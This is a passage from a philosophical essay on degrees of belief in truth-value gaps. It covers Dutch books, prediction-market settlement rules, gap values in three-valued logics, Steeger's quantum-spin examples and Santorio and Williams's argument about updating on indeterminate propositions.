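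Her caution can cost her money even when she is safe. Suppose that exactly one of the bets on A and not-A pays £1, and that a bookie offers them separately at £0.45 each. She may refuse both, because each bet has a negative expected value on some function in her set, and so she gives up a certain gain of £0.10. If the bookie offers the two as a package for £0.90, she accepts, since the package is worth £1 on every function.

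A more permissive rule lets her accept a bet if it is favourable according to at least one function in her set. She can then buy the bet on A for £0.85, following a function that gives A a credence of 0.9, and later buy the bet on not-A for £0.75, following a function that gives not-A a credence of 0.8. She has paid £1.60 for bets that together pay £1. To avoid this, she must let her first choice limit the later ones, for example by continuing to follow the same function. The agent whom Williams allows to judge and act either way risks the same loss if she changes her judgment between bets.

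Caie's agent is harder to test, because her price may be indeterminate. Caie argues that she can still choose the act with the highest expected utility when her credence is indeterminate. She can have exact probabilities for sets of possible worlds, so she can weigh outcomes in the standard way as long as the possible states of the world exclude one another and cover every case. "Patchy is determinately red", "Patchy is determinately not red" and "Patchy is a gap" meet both conditions, so she can price any bet that depends only on these. "Patchy is red" and "Patchy is not red" do not cover every case if excluded middle fails, so the method gives no price for a bet that Patchy is red until someone specifies what the bet pays if Patchy is a gap.

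Bowen's agent faces a similar problem. If it is indeterminate whether her credences in A run from 0.2 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.9, then it is also indeterminate whether she favours paying £0.50 for a bet that returns £1 if A is true. Every credence function in the first range recommends refusing the bet, and every one in the second recommends accepting it. She still has to accept or refuse, as Williams said of the agent who was offered Patchy.

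## What should fix the value of a gap

A bet that Patchy is red has no definite price until someone decides what it pays if Patchy is in between. Each view so far assumes an answer, and each is coherent relative to its own evaluation functions. Choosing between the views therefore requires a reason to prefer one set of evaluation functions. That reason might come from how bets ought to pay, what an all-knowing agent would believe, or logic.

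### What a bet on a gap pays

Suppose three bookmakers sell £1 bets on A, the proposition that Patchy is red. All of them pay £1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, but they treat gaps differently. For the agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the fair prices are:

| If A is a gap, the bookmaker | Price of a bet on A | Price of a bet on not-A |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the stake | 0.2 | 0.1 |
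| pays half | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| refunds the stake | ⅔ | ⅓ |

The agent's opinion of Patchy is the same at all three shops. Each bet is in effect a package of simpler bets on A's status. The half-paying bet combines a £1 bet on "determinately A", worth £0.20, with a £0.50 bet on "A is a gap", worth £0.35. A bookmaker could find out all three of her probabilities by selling the simpler bets separately. The price of a bet on A depends only on those probabilities and the terms of the contract, so it reveals a credence in A only if one of the contracts is the right one.

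Everyday talk about betting does not settle what value a gap should have. Someone who bets on A wins if A is true and loses if A is false. Under bivalence these conditions cover every case, but neither holds if A is a gap.

### How real markets settle

Prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, need rules for unclear outcomes. On Polymarket, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share nothing, and holders of a digital token, UMA, vote on outcomes that traders repeatedly dispute. According to UMA's guide to settling these questions, *Polymarket*, a share pays $0.50 by default if the answer cannot be determined. The guide's example is "Was the weather nice on January 6th, 2022?" If someone tries to settle that question on January 5th, the answer is that it is too early, and the market stays open. So the half payment is for questions that still have no answer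 when their time comes, not for the open future.

Metaculus, which scores forecasts instead of taking bets, leaves a question unscored if the facts are too unclear or if one of the question's assumptions fails. It treats conditional questions as de Finetti would, cancelling them when the condition is false. Manifold reverses the trades on a question that resolves "N/A", but it also lets the question's creator settle it at any percentage. Kalshi amended its rules so that the exchange decides on a fair division between the two sides if missing data make an outcome impossible to determine.

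These rules give different values, and most of them do not distinguish gaps from ignorance. *UMIP 107*, the proposal that introduced UMA's rule, covers any question whose answer "cannot be determined", which could apply equally to a lost record and a borderline patch. A contributor to Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* does distinguish them. The contributor argues that if a question's creator has disappeared, the right answer is "we don't know", and the market should pay a fair estimate of the probability that the creator would have said yes. That works for ignorance, but it sets no payout for Patchy unless there is a hidden answer whose probability one can estimate.

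In 2025 a Polymarket question asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. The word "suit" is vague, but the market paid "Yes" if photographs or video showed him in one and "No" otherwise. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* placed the outcome in a "grey area". Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that trading volume reached $242 million and that in the final vote "No Suit" received 93.25 per cent and "Unknown / 50-50" 0.02 per cent. Polymarket Guide also rules out refunds for markets that are merely disputed.

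The voters may have thought that the clothes were clearly not a suit. But the word "otherwise" would give the same result for a borderline suit, because it makes "No" a bet that A is not true rather than a bet on not-A. In a contract of this kind on Patchy, "Yes" would be worth £0.20 and "No" would be worth £0.80. The rejectionist, who has credence 0 in known gaps, would agree with the first price, but her credence in not-A is only 0.1.

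A trader in such a market also has to predict the voters. Suppose she thinks that, if Patchy is in between, there is a nine in ten chance that they will choose "No" and a one in ten chance that they will pay half. A bet on A is then worth 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = £0.235 to her. *The Defiant* notes that the ten largest voters held about 30 per cent of the tokens used in an average vote. On Metaculus, according to the post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, users have become skilled at spotting questions likely to resolve ambiguously.

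These customs would be evidence about rational belief if the sites had chosen them to match how confident one should be in a gap, but the sites give other reasons. Metaculus explains that two careful forecasters may reasonably read a question in different ways, and that scoring it would punish one of them unfairly. Kalshi's reason for how it settled a market on Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had even less to do with belief. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports that the exchange settled trades at 39.5 per cent, the odds when the market closed, because its rules prevent people from profiting from a death.

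None of these sites makes both sides lose, which a gap value of 0 would require, but this also isn't evidence against rejectionism. In a two-sided market, the losers' stakes pay the winners. If both sides lost, the exchange would have to keep the money and would profit from badly written questions.

### The bookie and the all-knowing agent

Williams separates two numbers that the coherence test treats as one. The cognitive load of a gap is the credence an all-knowing agent would have in it. The pragmatic load is the amount a bookie *ought* to pay on a £1 bet on it. The accuracy argument uses the cognitive load and the Dutch book argument uses the pragmatic load, so if the two loads differ, the arguments lead to conflicting requirements.

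Suppose the ideal credence in a gap is ½ but a bet on one pays nothing. On the strong Kleene tables, "A and not A" is a gap if A is a gap, and false otherwise. Someone who is certain that A is a gap should then have credence ½ in "A and not A", and no credence could be more accurate. But if she pays £0.50 for a £1 bet on it, she loses her money whatever colour Patchy is, because the bet never pays. The agent who gives a gap probability 0.7 has credence 0.35 in "A and not A", and if she pays £0.35 for the same bet, she loses that in every case.

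She could avoid a Dutch book by lowering her credences to 0.2 in A, 0.1 in not-A and 0 in the contradiction. But her credences in A and not-A would then be less accurate than 0.55 and 0.45, with a squared error 0.245 higher whether A is true, false or a gap. To avoid the sure loss, she must have credence 0 in "A and not A". To pass the accuracy test, her credence in it must be half the weight she gives to a gap. Both conditions hold only if that weight is 0, which means she is certain that A is not a gap.

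The conflict remains even if bets on gaps are refunded. If the ideal credence in a gap is ½, the agent's most accurate credence in A is 0.55. But the only credence allowed under the refund rule is ⅔, so if she holds 0.55, a bookie can again make her lose in every case.

Williams suggests several ways to make the payout on a gap agree with the ideal credence in it. One is to start from the ideal credence and set the payout to match, so that if a gap deserves to be half believed, the bookie should pay half. This explains the payout, but the accuracy argument cannot supply the ideal credence, since it only measures how far an agent's credences are from that ideal. The value needs some other justification, such as the rejectionist's idea that belief aims only at truth, or Smith's idea that belief should follow closeness to truth.

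One could instead start from the payouts, which are public, and an agent who knows them knows what a bet is worth to her. But if actual contracts determined ideal credences, the ideal credence in "Patchy is red" would vary from shop to shop. A payout can also differ from the ideal credence when there is no gap. In the Khamenei market, a "Yes" share paid 39.5 cents on the dollar, although the leader had died and an all-knowing agent would have been certain that he had left power. A defender can say that some contracts pay the wrong amount for a bet on the bare proposition. She then needs a standard for the right amount, and the obvious one is how far the proposition deserves belief.

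A further argument, which treats neither number as more basic, is that the two must agree because rationality would otherwise make inconsistent demands. Even if this is correct, it doesn't settle which number they agree on, since the demands are consistent whether both numbers are 0, ½ or 1. One could also conclude that one of the two tests is not a requirement of rationality.

The simplest response is to reject the assumption that a credence in A is always a fair price for a bet on A. The agent's prices for A and for "A and not A" could then be 0.2 and 0 while her credences were 0.55 and 0.35. But bets would no longer constrain her credence in A, which would leave only the accuracy test, and that test requires the ideal credence as an input.

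### Whether logic can decide

Each gap value produces its own logic if an argument is valid when the value never drops from premise to conclusion. With the strong Kleene tables, Williams matches them as follows:

| Gap value | An argument is valid if | Logic | "A and not A" entails everything | "A or not A" is a logical truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a true premise guarantees a true conclusion | Kleene's logic | yes | no |
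| 1 | a premise that is not false guarantees a conclusion that is not false | the logic of paradox, associated with Graham Priest | no | yes |
| ½ | it meets both of these conditions | symmetric logic | no | no |

Someone who already has views about logic could read the table from right to left and use those views to fix the gap value. Suppose she is sure that contradictions entail everything. If credence should never drop in a valid argument, her credence in "A and not A" can be no higher than her credence in an obvious falsehood, which is 0. On the Kleene tables, "A and not A" is a gap when A is, so the gap value must be 0. If she is instead sure that excluded middle is a logical truth, similar reasoning gives a gap value of 1.

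If she accepts neither principle, logic does not fix the value of a gap. Whether the value can drop from premises to conclusion depends only on the order of the values, so a gap value of 0.1 or 0.9 makes the same arguments valid as ½. She needs a rule about credence to single out ½, such as B(not-A) = 1 − B(A), which for a known gap requires g = 1 − g, so g = ½.

Under supervaluation, even the principles about contradiction and excluded middle don't help fix the value of a gap, since "A and not A" is false and "A or not A" is true when A is a gap. Williams compares several definitions of validity for supervaluationists and shows that they agree on every argument that does not contain "determinately". They disagree about arguments like "Patchy is red, so Patchy is determinately red". This argument is valid if validity requires only that the conclusion is true on all the acceptable lines whenever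 the premise is. An agent who is certain that Patchy is borderline has credence 0 in the conclusion, so she must then have credence 0 in the premise too. The argument is invalid if validity requires that the conclusion is always true on at least as large a share of the lines as the premise, because half the lines may count Patchy as red when none makes it determinately red. She can then have credence ½ in the premise. She could not learn which definition is correct from ordinary reasoning about red and orange things.

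Williams therefore chooses the definition of validity to fit the attitude. Someone who thinks we should reject gaps will want validity to preserve truth, and someone who thinks credence should match the share of lines will want it to preserve the share. Williams uses the same method to test a definition on which an argument is valid if no single line makes its premise true and its conclusion false. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin infinitely often, and treat each possible sequence of results as a line. "Not every toss will land heads" is true on a set of lines with measure 1, but false on the line where every toss lands heads. Someone who is certain that the measure is 1 should be certain that not every toss will land heads. The definition does not validate that inference, and Williams counts this against it. For the three-valued tables, Williams's comments on *Paracompleteness and credences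 in contradictions* similarly favour the "no drop" logic only on the assumption that certain attitudes to borderline cases are right.

Logic gives some independent evidence, because an unattractive logic counts against the gap value that leads to it. If valid arguments preserve the share of lines, a proposition can entail two others without entailing their conjunction. Let A be "Patchy is red" and let C be "Patchy is red if and only if the share of lines that count it as red is not exactly ½". If the share is not ½, C is true on the same lines as A. If the share is ½, C is true on exactly the lines where A is false, which are the other half. So C always has the same share as A, and A entails both A and C. But when the share is ½, no line makes both A and C true, so "A and C" has a share of 0 and A does not entail it.

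The rejectionist's definition has drawbacks too. "Patchy is red" entails "Patchy is determinately red", but "if Patchy is red, then Patchy is determinately red" is not a logical truth. One also cannot always reject a premise by deriving a contradiction from it, though the share-preserving logic still allows this. Since both sides have drawbacks, these do not settle whether a gap should have the value 0 or ½.

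### If the three values stand for nothing

Hartry Field avoids the question by treating the Kleene tables only as a device for working out which arguments are valid, as Williams explains. If the entries in the tables described real statuses, every sentence would have one of the three, and we could ask what an all-knowing agent would believe about a sentence with the middle status. Field denies that the entries describe anything. On his view, it makes no sense to ask which status "Patchy is red or not red" has, so there is no gap value to choose.

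Field's logic still constrains credences, and the agent with credences 0.2 and 0.1 still has credence 0.3 in "Patchy is red or not red". But the missing 0.7 now measures how far she is from accepting that Patchy is red or not red, rather than the probability that the sentence has a third status.

This reading also helps with the liar paradox. If the three statuses were real, we could easily define a strong "not" that turns both gaps and falsehoods into truths. A sentence that used it to deny its own truth would bring back the contradiction that gaps were meant to prevent. Williams points out in a post that someone who treats the tables as a mere device can write down a table for this "not" without accepting that it makes sense.

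But without real statuses, the accuracy argument has no ideal credences to measure against, and no status determines what a bookie should pay. Field can still use Paris's theorem, which shows that the credences that obey the Kleene rules are the weighted averages of tables with gaps set to 0. Here the theorem describes those credences but doesn't give the agent a reason to have them. The reason has to come from the logic itself, and much of Field's case for that logic rests on the liar paradox. Someone who prefers a different logic for vague words can accept all of that and still have credence 0.55 that Patchy is red.

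## A worked test: the properties of unmeasured electrons

Only a theory of vagueness could determine how much confidence to place in a vague proposition that is neither true nor false. Quantum mechanics provides a harder test because it gives exact probabilities for propositions that, on a common textbook view, are neither true nor false. Steeger uses propositions about electrons to compare three policies for such cases: assigning them all the same degree of belief, assigning them none, and letting the degree of belief vary from one proposition to another.

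### Quantum states and the Born rule

Electrons have a property called spin. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction always gives one of two results, "up" or "down" along that direction. The electron's quantum state fixes the probabilities of the two results. For one electron's spin, the state is a pair of numbers whose squares sum to 1, which we can picture as an arrow of length 1. (The numbers may be complex, but real ones are enough here.) The arrow (1, 0) stands for "up along the vertical" and (0, 1) for "down along the vertical". Every possible result also has an arrow. For a direction tilted 60° from the vertical, "up" has the arrow (√3/2, ½).

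The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, gives the probability of a result. One multiplies the two arrows number by number, adds the products and squares the sum. If the electron is in state (1, 0), the probability of "up" along the tilted direction is

(1 × √3/2 + 0 × ½)² = ¾,

and the probability of "down" is ¼. Along the vertical, "up" has probability 1. An agent who knows the state therefore knows what a vertical measurement would show and can give good odds on a tilted one. It is less clear what she should think about the spin along the tilted direction if nobody measures it.

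### When an electron has a property

Wallace (2016), in *What is orthodox quantum mechanics?*, describes the eigenvector–eigenvalue link, the rule that philosophers usually take as the standard answer. On this rule, a quantity has a definite value only if the state makes some result of measuring it certain. So "the spin is up along the tilted direction" is true if its Born probability is 1, false if it is 0, and otherwise neither true nor false. An electron in state (1, 0) has a definite spin along the vertical axis and no other.

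In 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker ruled out the simplest form of the view that the electron has a definite spin along every direction and the state only records what we know, which is like an epistemicist's view of Patchy. Steeger illustrates the result with a later proof by Cabello and colleagues, which uses 18 propositions about a pair of electrons and nine measurements. Each measurement has four possible results, exactly one of which should be true, and each proposition is a possible result of two of the measurements. Counting the true results measurement by measurement should therefore give nine, but this counts every true proposition twice, so the total has to be even.

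Some interpretations avoid truth-value gaps in other ways. *Unexpected Quantum Indeterminacy* (2024) quotes the observation that Bohmian mechanics and many versions of the many-worlds theory do without indeterminacy. *Copenhagenish interpretations of quantum mechanics* (Schmid, Yīng and Leifer, 2025) describes a family of views on which the quantum state is not an intrinsic property of the electron, and which ascribe few such properties, if any. Even those who accept the textbook view may doubt the link. *From Complementarity to Quantum Properties* (2026) points out that every state makes some quantity definite, so the link commits its defenders to infinitely many kinds of property, most of which have no counterpart in classical physics. Electrons are therefore an example of truth-value gaps only on some interpretations of the theory.

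### Steeger's trilemma

Someone who accepts the link faces what Steeger calls a trilemma. She can stop using Born probabilities as her credences in unmeasured properties. She can say that gaps have no ideal credence, which leaves an agent with no opinion on most propositions about electrons. Or she can keep the Born credences and give all gaps one value g, which leaves her open to a Dutch book.

Steeger defends keeping the Born credences by analogy with ordinary objects. An agent with credence 0.3 that she would find a billiard ball at a certain spot if she looked also has credence 0.3 that it is there. It seems natural to treat electrons the same way, and Steeger thinks dropping the practice merely to avoid a Dutch book would be ad hoc.

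### A Dutch book with two electrons

Steeger's example has two electrons, which we can call left and right. Their joint state is a list of four numbers, for up–up, up–down, down–up and down–down, with the left electron first. The state is (0, 1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal combination of up–down and down–up. Three propositions matter:

- a: the left electron's spin points up.
- b: the right electron's spin points down.
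- b′: the right electron's spin points in a certain direction 60° away from straight down.

If an experimenter measures both electrons along the vertical, the result is one of four combinations: "a and b", "a and not-b", "not-a and b" or "not-a and not-b". If she tilts the measurement on the right electron, b′ replaces b in each combination. The Born rule gives "a and b" the probability (1/√2)² = ½. It gives "a and b′" the probability (1/√2 × √3/2)² = 3/8, where √3/2 is the overlap between the arrows for "down" and for b′.

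The agent knows the state and adopts the Born probabilities as her credences. Two of them are 0, so the only states compatible with her credences are up–down, down–up and combinations of these. The table shows the value of each proposition in those states:

| Proposition | Born credence | Up–down | Down–up | Any combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | ½ | 1 | 0 | g |
| a and not-b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
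| not-a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not-a and not-b | ½ | 0 | 1 | g |
| a and b′ | 3/8 | g | 0 | g |
| a and not-b′ | 1/8 | g | 0 | g |
| not-a and b′ | 1/8 | 0 | g | g |
| not-a and not-b′ | 3/8 | 0 | g | g |

"a and b′" and "a and not-b′" have the same value in every column, so any weighted average of the columns gives them the same credence. But the Born credences are 3/8 and 1/8, so by the coherence theorem, some set of bets guarantees a loss for an agent who holds them.

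Steeger proves only that such a set exists, but one is easy to write down. Suppose first that g is greater than 0. The bookie sells the agent a £1 bet on "a and b′" for £3/8 and buys a £1 bet on "a and not-b′" from her for £1/8, so she has paid a net £1/4. The bookie also buys bets with a stake of £1/g on "a and not-b" and on "not-a and b". Her credence in each is 0, so she sells them for nothing.

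If the last two propositions are both false, she owes nothing on them. The state is then one of those in the table, the other two bets pay the same amount, and she has lost her £¼. If either proposition is true or a gap, its value is at least g, so she owes at least £1/g × g = £1. The other bets can pay her at most £1, so she still loses at least £¼. For example, let g = ½ and suppose that the left electron points up and the right one points along b′. She collects £1 on "a and b′". But "a and not-b" has a Born probability of ¼ in this state, so it is a gap, and she owes half of £2. Her net is 1 − 1 − ¼ = −£¼.

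If g = 0, the bookie sells her £1 bets on all eight propositions. Her four credences for each of the two measurements sum to 1, so she pays £2 in total. Each bet pays only if its proposition is true. The right electron cannot have a definite spin along both directions, so at most one of the eight propositions can be true, and she gets back at most £1.

The same problem arises with a single electron. Suppose an agent knows that it points up. Her Born credences for the tilted direction are then ¾ in "up" and ¼ in "down". Both propositions are gaps, and a constant g cannot be both ¾ and ¼. The same kind of book costs her at least £½. She buys a £1 bet on the first proposition for £¾, sells a £1 bet on the second for £¼, and sells a bet with a stake of £1/g on "the electron points down" for nothing. If g = 0, she can instead buy £1 bets on "up" and "down" for both directions, paying £2 for a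 return of at most £1.

### Giving up Born credences

An agent can avoid these books by averaging the values that the link assigns. If she knows the two-electron state, she then has credence g in each of the six propositions that are neither true nor false, and 0 in the other two. She can still use the Born rule for measurement results, because "the left electron would be found up" and "the left electron points up" are different propositions.

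This seems less ad hoc than Steeger allows. Finding a billiard ball at a spot is evidence about where it was, because looking at the ball doesn't put it there. A defender of the link denies that this holds for spin. She thinks an electron that points up has no spin along the tilted direction until someone measures it, so a credence of ¾ that the measurement will show "up" gives her no reason to be ¾ confident that the electron already had that spin. The step from a fair price to a credence in the result is also open to question. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) gives the Born rule's average as the fair price for performing a measurement, but treats the identification of that price with an expected result as an extra assumption.

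But constant gap values also have awkward results. The four combinations for a measurement are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. For the vertical measurement, two of the four are gaps, so the four credences sum to 2g, which is 1 only if g = ½. For the tilted measurement, all four are gaps, so the sum is 4g, which is 1 only if g = ¼. No single g therefore gives a total of 1 for both measurements.

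Under the equation that governs quantum states, the state of any object quickly spreads out, so that no region of space is certain to contain all of it. Wallace points out that, if the link is right, practically every object is therefore indefinite in position nearly all the time, including billiard balls. He calls this claim ridiculous and concludes that the link plays no part in quantum mechanics as physicists practise it. The link would also make "the ball is on the table" and "the ball is not on the table" both gaps with the same value g, though the first has a Born probability very close to 1. An agent who gives up Born credences for unmeasured electrons would have to explain why she keeps them for the ball. I think this argument, which doesn't depend on betting, counts more heavily against a constant value than the Dutch book does.

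### Leaving gaps without a credence

Steeger argues that Born credences are safe if gaps have no ideal credence, so that bets on them are called off, but the argument does not work. Under Steeger's definition, a set of bets is a Dutch book if the agent loses in every state in which all the propositions in the set have truth values. Each evaluation function for such a state agrees, on those propositions, with the Born probabilities for that state. Steeger has already shown that no set of bets at Born credences loses under every Born evaluation, and infers that these credences are safe here too. But the bookie now has to win only in the states in which all the propositions have truth values, and this may exclude the states in which the agent would not have lost.

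Suppose an agent bets on both "a and b" and "a and b′". If "a and b" is true, the right electron points straight down, so "a and b′" has a Born probability of ¾ and is a gap. If "a and b′" is true, "a and b" is a gap for the same reason. Both therefore have truth values only when both are false, for example when the left electron points down. The agent's credence in "a and b" is ½, so she pays £0.50 for a £1 bet on it and loses her money in every state where both have truth values, even if the stake on "a and b′" is zero. Steeger's definition counts only those states, so by that definition she is open to a Dutch book. The trouble with Patchy came from propositions stating that others are gaps. Quantum propositions never do this, but they run into the same difficulty.

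The inference is harmless in Steeger's source, which concerns measurement results. There, a set of bets covers one measurement, each possible result is true in some state that counts, and the Born credences are a weighted average of those cases.

One could change the definition to ignore only the states in which all the bets are void, as Gilio and Sanfilippo do, but Born credences still fail. Suppose the agent buys £1 bets on the six propositions in the table with credences above 0, for £2 in total. If one of the six is true, she gets back £0.50 from the void bets and £1 from the true one, so she loses £0.50. If none is true but at least one is false, she loses the price of each bet on a false proposition, which is at least £1/8. Otherwise all six bets are void and she gets her £2 back.

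An agent who knows that the electrons are in Steeger's state need not worry about this, because she is certain that all six bets are void. But suppose another agent thinks the state is either up–down or down–up, with equal probability. The Born rule gives her the same eight credences. In both states, one of the six propositions is true, so she is certain to lose £0.50. The fault is easy to see in her credence of 3/8 in "a and b′". This proposition is false in one state and neither true nor false in the other, so a bet on it can never win.

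Wroński and Godziszewski describe a rule from Itamar Pitowsky that avoids such books. The agent bets on the possible results of several measurements, and the bookie chooses one to perform and returns the money placed on the others. Any sure loss would then have to come from the bets on a single measurement, where quantum probabilities obey the classical rules. The rule is sensible for measurements, since an experimenter cannot perform incompatible ones together, but it is harder to justify for properties that nobody measures. If the left electron points down, "a and b" and "a and b′" are both false, so a bookie who knows the state could settle both bets.

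The agent can also have no credence in propositions that are neither true nor false, instead of keeping the Born credences in them. If she knows the state, her remaining credences are 0 or 1 and match the truth values, so every bet she makes breaks even. But she then has no more confidence in "a and b′" than in "a and not-b′". This is the restriction on belief that Steeger finds unappealing.

### Degrees of truth equal to Born probabilities

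Steeger's preferred view drops the link and lets properties be vague. In the two-electron state, "a and b′" is true to degree 3/8 and "a and not-b′" to degree 1/8. If credence should match expected degree of truth, as Smith holds, an agent who knows the state should have credences equal to the Born probabilities.

Each state now has one evaluation function, which gives every proposition its Born probability. Steeger proves that, if the system has finitely many dimensions, as spins do, an agent with credences in all the propositions is coherent if and only if her credences are Born credences. These include the credences of someone who is unsure of the state and averages the Born probabilities of the states she considers possible. The proof applies the coherence theorem. In finitely many dimensions a limit of quantum states is itself a quantum state, so the set of evaluation functions is closed,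 and its weighted averages are exactly the Born credences. With the earlier bets, in the two-electron state, "a and b′" now pays £3/8, the agent owes £1/8 on "a and not-b′" and nothing on the other two, and she breaks even.

These degrees do not follow Smith's truth-functional rules. In the two-electron state, a, b and not-b are each true to degree ½, but "a and b" has degree ½ while "a and not-b" has degree 0. The version on which a proposition's degree is the share of acceptable lines that make it true also breaks these rules, and it also gives contradictions no credence. But the electron degrees cannot be shares of lines, because a line would have to make exactly one result of every measurement true, and the proof with 18 propositions shows that no line can.

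Pykacz (2014), in *Can many-valued logic help to comprehend quantum phenomena?*, arrives at the same degrees by starting from Aristotle's sea battle. Propositions about future measurements are not yet true or false, and the Born rule determines how close each is to being true. Pykacz gives an "or" statement the sum of its parts' degrees, up to a limit of 1, so "the photon will pass through the filter or it will not" is fully true. The matching rule for "and" adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. This rule would give "a and b" degree 0 instead of ½. Pykacz's main theorem relies on the rule for "or" only where the parts exclude each other.

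A credence of ½ in a borderline patch looks the same as a credence of ½ in an unseen coin, but with electrons the difference between indeterminacy and ignorance can show up in other credences. The agent who knows the two-electron state and the agent who is unsure between up–down and down–up have the same credence in each of the eight propositions in the table. Let a′ be the proposition that the left electron points exactly opposite to the direction in b′. The first agent's credence in "a′ and b′" is then 1/8, while the second's is 5/16. Some differences still don't show up, since someone unsure whether an electron points up or down has the same credences about its spin, in every direction, as someone unsure whether it points left or right.

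It is less clear what it means for an electron to point up to degree ¾. *Non-Accessible Mass and the Ontology of GRW* (2020) describes a view on which an electron has both spins, to degrees that sum to 1, and a rival on which it has neither. *Do quantum propositions obey the principle of excluded middle?* (2018) objects that truth degrees have no standard interpretation. If they are an agent's degrees of belief, for example, as on the Bayesian approach to quantum mechanics, they can't explain which degrees of belief she ought to have. Steeger also considers reading the propositions as claims about what the electron is disposed to do when measured. The degree is then the probability of a result, which is clear enough, but the view no longer describes the electron's spin before the measurement.

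### The published version

Steeger's *Publications* does not list the preprint. The closest paper there is *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (Steeger 2018), published in a journal in 2019. It keeps the theorem for finitely many dimensions but applies it to estimates of chances, not to credences in an electron's properties. Every state gives every measurement result a chance, so there are no gaps, and neither the trilemma nor the claim about gaps without a credence reappears. A footnote still allows the chances to be read as degrees of truth.

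Steeger also replaces the betting argument with one from accuracy, partly because it may be impossible to find out the actual chances and so settle the bets. The two arguments can disagree about systems with infinitely many dimensions, such as a particle with a position. Steeger describes a measurement result whose chance is positive in every state given by an arrow, but can be as small as one likes. An estimate of 0 for this result is open to a Dutch book, like a credence of 0 in a proposition whose value could be ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. But no other estimate is closer to the chance in every one of those states, so Steeger counts the estimate of 0 as rational. On this view, a sure loss is a fault only if there is a minimum amount that the bettor must lose.

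## Learning a proposition that may be a gap

An agent's credences change when she learns something. Let B(C | A) be the credence she would have in C after learning A and nothing else. On the standard theory, the ratio formula gives this conditional credence:

B(C | A) = B(A and C) / B(A).

If someone has credence 0.6 that it is raining and 0.3 that it is raining and windy, her credence in wind becomes 0.5 when she learns that it is raining. Santorio and Williams ask what happens when the proposition learned, A, may be a gap, that is, neither true nor false. From modest assumptions about learning, they derive that someone certain that A is a gap should have credence 0 in A, a view that most people want to avoid.

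### From certainty to credence zero

The argument has four premises:

- Certainty: anyone who is certain of A must be certain that A is determinate, in the sense of determinately true.
- Identity: B(A | A) = 1.
- Bound: if B(C | A) = 1, then B(C) is at least as high as B(A).
- Closure: if B is rational and B(A) is above 0, the credences she would have after learning A are rational too.

Santorio and Williams support Certainty with an example about betting. Someone who is certain that Frida is tall should bet on it at almost any odds, which would be strange if they suspected that Frida was only borderline tall.

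The proof starts from any rational B that gives A a credence above 0:

1. B(A | A) = 1, by Identity.
2. If B(A | A) = 1, then B(determinately A | A) = 1. This is Certainty, applied to the credences she would have after learning A, which are rational by Closure.
3. So B(determinately A | A) = 1.
4. So B(determinately A) ≥ B(A), by Bound.

An agent who is certain that A is a gap has credence 0 in "determinately A", so by line 4 she has credence 0 in A. An agent with credence 0.2 in "Patchy is determinately red" can have a credence of at most 0.2 in "Patchy is red". Her credence can't be lower, because A follows from "determinately A", so it is 0.2, as Field has it. The same steps give 0.1 for "Patchy is not red".

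The result is surprising because Field's opponents seem to accept Certainty as well. Whether they recommend a credence of ½, agnosticism or some special kind of uncertainty, they agree that someone who suspects a gap should not be certain of A. On Smith's formula, for example, a person's credence in A is 1 only if A is fully true in every world to which that person gives any probability. The proof would work even if the only attitudes were belief, agnosticism and disbelief, as long as one could rank them by strength.

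Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Since the proof deals with one proposition at a time, she could accept credence 0 for Patchy but reject a premise for the open future. Santorio and Williams find it particularly implausible to accept credence 0 in every case, though they allow that a decisive theoretical argument might override this judgment. Their examples include catching a train and "If I roll a fair die, it will land even", which many theories count as indeterminate, though nobody would give it credence 0.

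### Being certain of a gap

Certainty fails if bets on gaps are void. In that case, an agent who gives probability 0.2 to A being true, 0.8 to A being a gap and 0 to A being false has credence 1 in A. This is the right result for conditionals, since someone who expects a dry day can still be certain that the match will be off if it rains.

It also fails for agents who apply the classical rules to vague propositions. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, assumes that rational credences obey the probability axioms and can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even given all the precise facts. Suppose an agent knows Patchy's exact shade, which is borderline red, and has credence ½ that Patchy is red. If she then learns that Patchy is red, the ratio formula raises her credence to 1. But she is still certain of the shade, so she is certain both that Patchy is red and that it is not determinately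 red.

Santorio and Williams argue against this from a weaker principle, that nobody who is certain that A is not determinate should be certain of A. Suppose an agent is certain of A but thinks that Patchy may be in between. Given that Patchy is in between, she is certain that A is not determinate, so by the weaker principle she is less than certain of A. But someone who is certain of A should be certain of it given any world she thinks possible, so she was not certain of A after all.

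An epistemicist can reject the weaker principle. If a hidden line separates red from not-red, an oracle could tell the agent which side the shade falls on, and she would learn a fact. Someone who denies there is any such fact has to explain what the agent learned, and I don't see what they could say.

### How each agent responds to the news

The ratio formula works on the construction in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, and all four premises hold. The agent's credence in A covers only the cases where A is determinately true, so, given A, her credences in A and in "determinately A" are both 1. Learning that Patchy is red therefore rules out the in-between shades as well as the orange ones.

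With a gap value of ½ and the strong Kleene tables, the formula can give a proposition more credence than its highest possible truth value. In an example from Williams, an agent who is certain that A is a gap has credence ½ in A and also ½ in "A and not A". If she learns A, the formula gives "A and not A" a credence of ½ ÷ ½ = 1. But this proposition is never more than half true, so she would pay £1 for a bet that returns at most £0.50. For the agent who has only glimpsed Patchy, credence in the contradiction would rise from 0.35 to 0.35/0.55 = 0.64, which is also above ½.

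Williams replaces the formula with a more general procedure. Ordinary updating on A takes all the probability away from worlds where A is false, leaves the worlds where A is true alone, and then rescales so that the total is 1. Williams instead multiplies each world's probability by the value of A there, so that a world where A is half true keeps half its probability:

| | Before | Multiplied by the value of A | Rescaled (divided by 0.55) |
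|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| A is false | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A is a gap | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

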